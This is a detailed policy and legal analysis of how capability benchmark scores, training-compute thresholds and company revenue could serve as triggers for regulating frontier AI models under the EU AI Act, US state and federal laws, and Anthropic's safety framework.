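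A benchmark should be widely accepted, for example with more than 100 citations, and should measure general abilities or an ability that the other benchmarks miss. Its questions should be public so that providers can test their own models. As a guide, running it should cost no more than about $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. A benchmark should be removed from the set when it is saturated, meaning that the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

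The weights come from principal component analysis. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested 33 models on the first four benchmarks. They rescaled the results and took the first principal component as the measure of general capability. With scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, the calculation reduces to

score = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

where G is the model's result on GPQA Diamond, P on MMLU-Pro, M on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval.

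A score of 0 is the average of the 33 models. GPQA Diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because models' results on it vary less, so each point makes more difference to a model's relative position. After adjustment for spread, the four benchmarks have almost equal weights, from 23% to 26%.

The threshold is the score of a model that the regulator considers borderline for the class. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4o, which gives a threshold of 0.99. They note that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic choices.

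| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.4% | 53.5% | 61.4% | 82.3% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
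| Amazon Nova Pro | 68.8% | 43.9% | 49.2% | 81.7% | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach the score threshold. DeepSeek-V3 passes it easily, although its training took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the compute threshold. This figure uses the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. A score threshold could therefore cover capable models that the compute presumption misses.

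Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which the benchmarks are weighted equally or the regulator sets the weights. A plain average of the four results puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o, so the statistical method makes little difference here. The choice of reference model matters far more. If it were o1-preview, only two of the 33 models would reach the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator, on legal, policy and risk grounds, so their score ranks models but does not determine how many count as "most advanced".

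To save money, they suggest testing in steps. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. Otherwise the provider runs GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with illustrative minimums of 40% and 45%, and only then the more expensive benchmarks. A provider that wants a low score therefore has an incentive to make its model underperform on the first test. Gemini 1.5 Flash would have needed no further tests if it had scored 3.5 points lower on MMLU-Pro. In the full formula, the same loss would have lowered its score by only 0.09, leaving it well above the threshold.

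### Missing scores and validation

A few of the 33 models lacked results on some benchmarks, so Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated the missing results from the pattern in the rest of the table. These estimates assume that each model follows that pattern, so they cannot reveal an unusual strength or weakness. They may be adequate for calculating weights, but a provider could fairly object if an estimated result decided its model's status.

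Some of the measured results are clearly unreliable too. DeepSeek-R1 ranks 31st out of 33 because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering, which Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above o1-preview, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept and write that a real version would need to be far more rigorous.

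They tested the method by changing the data and comparing the new ranking with the original. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair of models keeps its order and −1 when every pair reverses.

| Change | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swap places, out of 528 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors of 2.5 points (standard deviation) | 0.97 | 9 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 | 18 to 23 |
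| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 | 31 to 53 |

Removing 20 of the 33 models before calculating the weights also made little difference, with an average of 0.98. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, though they call this analysis preliminary.

The results show that small errors barely change the overall ranking, but not that models near the legal threshold are classified reliably. Most pairs of models in the table are too far apart for small errors to reverse their order, whereas the threshold matters for the few models close to it. Mistral Large missed it by about 0.05, which equals three more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Independent errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark, the smallest that Hobbhahn and colleagues tried, shift a model's score by about 0.13 (one standard deviation). With errors of that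 size, Mistral Large would cross the threshold in more than a third of repetitions.

The first principal component explains 69% of the variation in these data, and the second another 18%. Hobbhahn and colleagues caution that nobody has fully shown what the components mean, and that they can change with the models and benchmarks in the sample. They recommend that any policy based on their method leave room to replace it.

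### Applying the proposal to today's models

A model that answers every question correctly scores 4.90, the formula's maximum. In the sample from early 2025, o3-mini already scored 3.11. As models approach the maximum, the same difference in ability produces a smaller difference in score. Two models that answer 95% and 99% of questions correctly on all four benchmarks would score only 0.4 apart. On the curve used in item response theory, they differ in ability as much as two models at 50% and 84%, whose scores would be 3.5 apart.

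The rule for removing saturated benchmarks takes effect late. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval might have been saturated by May 2025, but the three best models in their table scored 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so the rule would have kept it. If 2% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly may never score within one point of 100%. The regulator can lower the assumed maximum, but it would first have to find the errors, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified.

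Replacing a benchmark means calculating new weights and a new threshold, so 0.99 on the old scale can't be carried over to the new one. The regulator would also have to run the reference model on the new tests, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. The Commission has not added any benchmarks in more than two years, so it would need a much faster procedure to keep that schedule.

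Contamination can distort the scores because the proposal favours public questions, such as the HumanEval problems that Baidu's model could recite. If Amazon Nova Pro had memorised HumanEval and scored 100% instead of 81.7%, its score would have risen from 0.74 to 1.10, above the threshold, without any gain in ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could keep hidden test sets, and they would forbid providers from training on test questions to raise or lower the score. They expect statistical analysis and whistleblowers to expose violations. Accidental contamination is harder to deal with, because a provider can break such a rule without knowing it.

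In the proposal, providers can run the tests themselves, following exact instructions and possibly using software from the regulator. They would let the model reason before answering, give it no solved examples, and average three runs on every question-and-answer benchmark except MMLU-Pro, which needs only one. If the regulator gets a much better result with the same methods, the regulator's result is used. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect customers to deter providers from deliberately underperforming, which works only if customers and the regulator see the same tests.

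For agentic tasks, the proposal calls for only basic tools, on the grounds that regulators need to compare models rather than find their maximum ability. The Code of Practice requires much more thorough testing after classification. A model whose abilities show only with better tools could therefore score too low to enter the class and never receive the tests that would reveal them. Independent checks would help, and civil society groups want the EU to fund more of them. Their open letter asks for the capacity to verify providers' reported compute and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

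### When a rival improves

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities relative to those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects the level of these capabilities to rise over time and therefore "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level". As the most advanced models improve, ordinary models will eventually exceed any fixed benchmark score or amount of compute.

The scores in the table, which Hobbhahn and colleagues measured, show how a relative rule would work. Under one such rule, with a margin invented for this example, a model belongs in the class if its score is within 1.5 of the best model's. Before OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, o1-preview had the highest score in the sample, 2.79, so the threshold was 1.29. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 1.34, was in the class. After the release, the best score was 3.11 and the threshold rose to 1.61. Gemini 1.5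 Flash dropped out of the class, although the model itself had not changed.

With a fixed threshold of 0.99, Gemini 1.5 Flash would have stayed in the class, and so would every later model that outperformed GPT-4o. Google could have predicted this from its own tests, whereas under the relative rule it would have needed to know what OpenAI was about to release. The Commission also compares a model with the leaders at the time of notification, so two equally capable models could be classified differently if one provider notified the Commission before o3-mini's release and the other after it.

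The case for a relative rule is partly practical, because a small evaluation unit can closely examine a few leading models but not every model that exceeds an old threshold. People also understand new models' abilities least, which is another reason to concentrate on them. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code argue that the compute threshold may soon fail to single out the most advanced models. They call on the Commission to update it and to give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

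However, a model can still be harmful after a better one appears. If criminals can use the better model just as easily, the older one may add little to the danger, but it can be easier to misuse if its safeguards are weaker or its weights are public. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object more broadly that less advanced models can also cause widespread harm through manipulation, discrimination and false information. They see no clear reason to call such risks systemic only at the frontier.

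Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating a fixed score every six months, which would make a provider's duties predictable between updates. But each update could still end those duties for models whose risks had stayed the same.

### Whether high capability is enough

A provider might accept that its model is as capable as the leading models but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Act supports two readings of this case, which differ in how much a capability score could prove.

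On one reading, high-impact capabilities alone do not establish systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or harmful effects, and be able to spread widely. Article 52(2) allows a provider to show that its model "exceptionally" poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission agrees that such cases may exist, although models with high-impact capabilities typically do present systemic risks. Hobbhahn and colleagues claim only to measure capability, and leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under the Act. Another study in the same collection proposes adding safety benchmarks to the capability test.

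On the opposing reading, high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the class. Article 51(1) lists no further condition, and under recital 111 a model with such capabilities should count as presenting systemic risks. The Commission also refuses to exempt a model because of its safeguards. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep managing.

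The opposing reading better fits the rules for entering the class, since a provider's duties begin without any finding about harm. The first reading describes a narrow way out of the class, for which the provider bears the burden of proof. It is unclear how narrow, because the Commission gives no example of a highly capable model that would qualify and has ruled out the most obvious argument.

A reliable capability score could determine whether a model enters the systemic-risk class, but a provider seeking an exemption would need other evidence, such as how many people can use the model and what harm it could do them. The Commission would also need such evidence to designate a widely used model that is less capable than the leading ones. Article 51 allows it to do so if the model has an equivalent "impact", which capability scores do not measure.

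## Why US laws use training compute and revenue instead of scores

The EU Act mentions benchmarks in its rule for classifying models, but the US laws on frontier models do not. California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which models they cover and revenue to decide which companies have the heaviest duties. The main federal bill also uses spending on AI as a criterion. These quantities reveal less about a model's abilities than a good test does, but a company can know them before a model exists, and a court can check them without running a test.

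### The four definitions

Under California's SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The strictest rules apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally also set a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. According to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, and Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition.

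| Law | Status in December 2026 | Training compute | Company size for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million a year |
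| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over 36 months. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

Smaller companies that train a frontier model still have some duties under the state laws, such as publishing a report on each new model. Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, and SB 53 requires them to follow it. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such state requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

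Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the federal bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

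The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with the state laws. The draft required more than $50 million in revenue for a company to count as a frontier developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops that condition from the general definition and uses it, together with spending, to define large frontier developers. Revenue and spending both include affiliated companies and cover the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month.

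State and federal law could therefore treat the same company differently. Suppose three companies have each trained a frontier model. The first earned $600 million last year but has spent only $700 million on AI development in three years, so it counts as large under the state laws but not under the federal bill. The second has earned $60 million and spent $2 billion in three years, so it counts as large only under the federal bill. The third has spent $3 billion and sold nothing, so it doesn't count as large under either.

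The federal bill would also let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation, but lowering them would take a new Act of Congress. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. SB 53 requires an annual reassessment of its definitions.

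### Where benchmarks enter the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act gives benchmarks a role in auditing. Independent verification organisations, which are private auditors licensed by the government, would assess very large developers. An applicant for a licence must submit a plan that lists the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use and explains how it will keep its methods up to date as models and companies change.

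The Under Secretary may grant an auditor's licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and must revoke it if new technology makes the methods obsolete. An auditor could therefore lose its licence because a benchmark became saturated. Saturation would not change which developers the law covers, because that depends on compute, revenue and spending.

Auditors use these tests to judge whether a developer's safeguards and internal controls keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Under the bill, risk is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. A general capability score could inform estimates of both, since a more capable model may do more good and more harm. An auditor would also need evidence about misuse and safeguards. Two licensed auditors could choose different tests for the same developer.

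### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best first filter for general-purpose models. It is a simple count that developers can estimate before training, and they can rarely cut it without weakening the model. Firms that rent out chips can also confirm it without seeing the model or its data.

Another advantage of compute thresholds is that large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for 10²⁶. A threshold at 10²⁶ therefore excluded university groups and small companies without legislators having to list them as exceptions.

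*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Heim and Koessler favour this approach because later stages typically added about 1% to the total, and because developers would otherwise have to recalculate for every modified version. The FRONTIER Act also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results) and other substantial changes. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would be a frontier model under the bill but not under Heim and Koessler's count. The bill's approach suits recent models better, because developers have put much more computation into reinforcement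 learning since 2024.

Outside checks also work less well in practice than in principle, because many developers no longer publish the necessary figures. Epoch AI fills some of the gaps by inferring compute from benchmark scores. Its estimates for models whose compute was known were off by an average factor of 2.2. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly put it above the EU threshold. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the model exceeds the US threshold. A regulator could do better with access to company records or cloud bills, but without them it would be relying on the benchmark scores that compute was supposed to replace.

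### How a compute threshold ages

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that improvements in language model methods had the same effect as doubling the compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ two years later. Under Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a sixfold reduction each year, it would take about 3 × 10²⁴.

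Distillation is a quicker way to get below the threshold, because the smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. A small model whose own training stays below 10²⁶ operations falls outside the usual definition of a frontier model. Its developer still counts as a frontier developer if it also trained the large model, but a different company that distilled the same large model might not. New York's original text addressed this problem, but the March amendments removed that provision.

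Improvements after pre-training can have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. At the lower figure, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁶. Reasoning models also do much of their computing while they answer questions, and training-compute thresholds don't include it. A model can therefore perform much better than another with the same training compute if its developer lets it work longer on each problem.

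The number of models above any fixed threshold is growing. In mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and could not rule out another 22. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with 61 and 528 in its low and high scenarios for 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

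These projections exclude many variants of the same model, so a law that treated each variant separately would cover more models. They also overstate growth in the number of regulated companies, because one company can release many models. The revenue and spending tests in US law limit the heaviest duties to a few large developers, even if hundreds of models cross the compute threshold.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A legislator worried about unfamiliar abilities at the frontier has reason to raise it as the largest training runs grow. Epoch AI's central projection is that the compute of the largest run will grow 4.6-fold a year, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to rise to about 2 × 10²⁷ after two years to stay at the same fraction of that run. A legislator worried about a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, has reason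 to lower the threshold, which would have to fall to 1.6 × 10²⁵ or below over the same period to keep covering models with the same abilities.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Yet it also requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If those advances reduce the compute needed to train dangerous abilities, the threshold would need to fall, which the same section does not allow. As more efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, smaller companies can also afford 10²⁶ operations, and the threshold starts to cover companies it was meant to exempt.

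### A capability definition or a company definition

Maldonado wants Congress to give the task of defining frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI testing body. The center would consult the private sector, base the definition on "capabilities relevant to the risks", and update it regularly. Maldonado argues that a fixed compute threshold imposes audits and reports on developers of harmless models while missing dangerous models trained more efficiently.

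This proposal addresses the main fault of compute thresholds, but it differs from adopting a general index because the relevant capabilities would include skill at hacking or designing pathogens, which a composite score mostly obscures by averaging or leaves out. The center would need access to unreleased models and good tests of those skills. It could not apply the definition until a model existed, so duties during training would still need another trigger.

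In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating large AI developers as companies, using triggers such as spending on AI research and development, instead of sorting individual models. They think much of the risk comes from what a company does, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally before release. A rule for the whole company also still applies when its researchers find a cheaper training method or split a product into several models.

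The federal bill's spending tiers come close to company-based coverage, although a company must first have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. Company-based coverage misses small organisations. A group with little money could distil a capable model or modify one whose weights are public, and neither its finances nor its training compute would attract attention. Congress could use the center's tests for such groups and still use company size for everyone else. That would require two sets of rules, and regulators would have to find a small group before anyone could test its model.

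The table compares the measures with the properties that make a trigger workable.

| Property | Training compute | Revenue and spending | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available early | Yes, as an estimate before training | Yes, although a new company may have little revenue | No, the model has to exist |
| Hard to manipulate | Fairly, but distillation and extra computing at use get around it | Fairly, though companies can reorganise or time their spending | No, a developer can choose weak settings or hold the model back |
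| Stable | The count stays the same, but the ability it buys rises | Varies with business and inflation | Changes when the publisher recalculates or replaces tests |
| Related to harm | Loosely, through capability | Very loosely, through the scale of the company's work | More closely, but general ability is not danger |
| Open to challenge | Yes, with training records and cloud bills | Yes, with company accounts | Only with access to the model and the test questions |

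A composite score is more closely related to harm than training compute or company size is. More efficient training methods can also make a compute threshold outdated, but not a score threshold. These advantages matter more for deciding which safeguards a model needs than for choosing which companies to examine, so legislators lose little by using compute and company size to choose the companies.

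### Legal obstacles to adopting a private index

Even a technically excellent index would raise legal problems if Congress or a state legislature used it as a regulatory trigger. One problem is vagueness. The early version of SB 1047 referred to benchmarks "commonly used" to measure general performance but didn't name any, so two careful developers could have chosen different tests and reached opposite conclusions about the same model. US courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it requires, although they usually tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses. Naming an index, a version and a threshold score would remove most of the vagueness but tie the law to a private publisher's method.

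The Constitution also limits how far Congress can hand its lawmaking power to others. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that Congress may let an agency make rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Courts have found that statutes easily meet this requirement, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept the test, which some commentators had expected it to tighten, and upheld a telephone subsidy scheme by six votes to three.

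A law that gives power to a private body is more vulnerable in court. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court rejected a law that let part of the coal industry set binding labour terms for the rest. The Court has accepted private help where a public agency keeps control. In the telephone case, a private company calculated the money needed, but the Federal Communications Commission had the final say. A statute that covered every model with an ECI of 165 "as published by Epoch AI" would lack that control. Epoch AI's staff could bring a company under the law by adding benchmarks or changing a statistical assumption, without any official approving the result.

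Congress could avoid this by adopting one fixed version, but it would soon be out of date. A regulation that refers to an outside document normally covers only the edition approved at the time. Adopting a later edition requires another rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposal, collects comments, answers them and usually waits at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that going from proposal to final rule takes several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Artificial Analysis went through nine versions of its index in less than a year, so it could stop using a version before an agency finished adopting it.

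Congress can shorten the procedure or set deadlines, and an agency can skip steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department waived the usual waiting period in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. But shortening or skipping the comment period gives developers and outside researchers less chance to point out broken questions or a badly chosen weight. Without the notice that the period provides, a company could learn that its duties had changed only when the publisher recalculated the index, even though its model was the same.

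A company that disputed its score would also have to challenge the official who relied on the index, rather than the index's publisher. Courts can review whether an agency explained its decision and considered the evidence, but Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis are not agencies. The official would need to justify the publisher's choice of tests and weights, which is harder when the test questions are secret.

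The agency's own authority could also be in dispute. Until 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under the doctrine of *Chevron* deference. The Institute for Law & AI illustrates its effect with the Department of Energy's definition of a "small electric motor". In 2010 the department included motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that motors of 1 horsepower or more were too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), so a court would now be more likely to decide for itself which reading was better. An agency that read "frontier model" to mean a model above a certain index value would face the same test, unless Congress had clearly given it the power to choose the measure.

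The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending figures, but nothing in that provision permits a switch to scores. A broader grant of power could be challenged under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. The Institute for Law & AI imagines an agency that has used compute for ten years and then adds a capability threshold to cover a new kind of model trained with little compute. A court might hold that Congress had never clearly approved the change, even if the statute let the agency update the "technical conditions" for coverage.

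US law relies on private standards in other areas. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 made a toy safety standard from ASTM International, a private standards organisation, legally binding. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version automatically takes effect 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission finds within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. Toy makers can read the requirements and test their products before selling them, but an AI developer could not fully do the same with an index that used secret questions or recalculated old scores.

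Credit ratings are a closer parallel, because a private company judges each product and may revise its judgement. A 1984 federal law gave special treatment to mortgage securities that a recognised agency had rated in one of its two highest categories. Many other financial rules used ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by the issuers gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress removed ratings from several statutes, including the 1984 law, and told federal agencies to replace them in their own rules with other standards of creditworthiness. An AI index with legal force could create a similar conflict of interest if its publisher earned money from the developers it scored, although a developer seeking to avoid regulation would want a low score instead of a high one.

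## How company safety frameworks turn an index into a binding test

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, though it does not mention capability indices. Anthropic's framework has a threshold that depends on how fast AI capabilities improve. The company checks this threshold partly with the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index serves as evidence about a legal duty. In 2026 the index's results fell on both sides of the threshold. Anthropic therefore based its decisions mostly on other evidence, much of which only the company and a few outside reviewers could see.

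### How a framework becomes binding

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, added by SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses these thresholds, but under section 22757.15 it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to comply with its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty.

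Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, is voluntary and leaves the definitions in laws such as SB 53 to separate documents. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, both documents set the same threshold for automated AI research. Under SB 53, Anthropic can be penalized for breaking a commitment in the FCF, but not for breaking the same commitment in a purely voluntary policy.

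Anthropic also judges its own threshold, which is met if the company determines that certain conditions hold, so the Attorney General could not win a case just by showing that the AECI was rising twice as fast as before. A stronger case would be that Anthropic never made the determination, or made it and then failed to act. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

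A developer can also rewrite its test. The voluntary policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework, provided it publishes any material change within 30 days and explains it.

### The doubling threshold

Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration" that is probably due to automation.

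A dramatic acceleration requires the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" to double, or Anthropic to expect it to double. The new rate must be at least twice the rate the company would otherwise expect, and also at least twice the fastest rate it has seen over three or more generations of models without significant help from AI. For example, if the expected rate is 11 index points a year and the fastest earlier rate was 12, progress has to reach 24 points a year.

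It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research rather than to more staff, more computing or generally higher productivity. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, so the threshold can be met before Anthropic is sure of the cause.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which is different from making researchers twice as productive. In Anthropic's example, computing and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9. Two such years give a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means growing 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

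Anthropic's voluntary policy calls for measures such as ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and outside review of the company's risk reports once a model crosses this threshold. Anthropic also recommends that developers at this level be able to protect their models from theft by state-backed attackers, but it does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

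The threshold specifies neither an index nor a method for measuring aggregate capabilities, so Anthropic could switch to another measure without changing the rule. The AECI is therefore one piece of evidence, and even a clear doubling on it would not establish the cause.

### Data and slope ratio

In April 2026, Anthropic fitted the AECI to results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's public data, while most of the benchmarks were internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal results, which is another reason not to compare AECI values with the public ECI. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers.

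To measure acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' AECI values against time. It uses each model's best setting and ignores any model that fails to beat the previous best. Like Ho and colleagues, it then calculates the ratio of the slopes of two straight lines, but it chooses the breakpoint between the lines itself instead of using a computer to find the best one.

Suppose the best model's score has risen by 1 point a month, reaching 118 in month 18, 121 in month 21 and 124 in month 24. A new model in month 27 scores 133, although the trend predicts 127. To keep the arithmetic simple, the later line in this example runs straight from the breakpoint to the new model.

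| Breakpoint | Points gained since then | Months since then | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Month 21 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Month 18 | 15 | 9 | 1.7 |

The three ratios describe the same models, yet one is above 2, one equals it and one is below. In general,

slope ratio = 1 + J / (s × t)

where J is the number of points by which the newest model exceeds the old trend, s is the old slope and t is the time since the breakpoint. A late breakpoint makes t small and the ratio large. The ratio is also sensitive to the last score. If the new model scored 130 instead of 133, the ratios would be 2.0, 1.5 and 1.3.

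Errors of that size are realistic. Anthropic calculates its 95% intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The intervals it has published for its leading models are 7 to 11 points wide. These may be too narrow, because the refits use most of the same benchmarks. For a simple average, this method gives intervals only about half as wide as ordinary sampling theory does. Anthropic mentions no correction for this in the captions that explain the intervals.

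### The result for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced the slope ratio in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before the latest release, and reported ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Taken literally, the lowest ratio falls short of the required doubling, and the highest is more than twice the requirement.

Anthropic checked whether the bend was an artefact by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at first. It found that the ratio was relatively stable but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. It considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty.

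Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up but that AI had not doubled its pace, and gave four reasons. It traced the gains it could identify to human research, and the people involved confirmed in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. If this is right, it settles the question, because the threshold counts only acceleration due to automation. But outsiders cannot check it, since the details are commercially sensitive. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", though it gave external reviewers more detail.

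The argument from timing is weaker. Mythos Preview's score reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. Anthropic reasons that even if AI caused an acceleration, it would have come from those models and not the one under assessment. But if the earlier models had doubled the pace of progress, the company would already have crossed its threshold, and a more capable successor would hardly bring it back below. The measure is also delayed, since it can detect a model's contribution to research only after its successors exist.

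The third reason concerns productivity. Technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argues that progress rises much less than productivity because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimates that doubling progress would take a productivity increase roughly ten times as large.

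The estimate depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If progress grows as a power of output, and doubling progress takes a 40-fold increase in output, the exponent is about 0.19. A fourfold increase in output then speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. With an exponent of 0.5, the same increase would double progress. The survey figure is also uncertain. METR, whose findings Anthropic printed in September, suspected that staff had overestimated the effect, which would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research.

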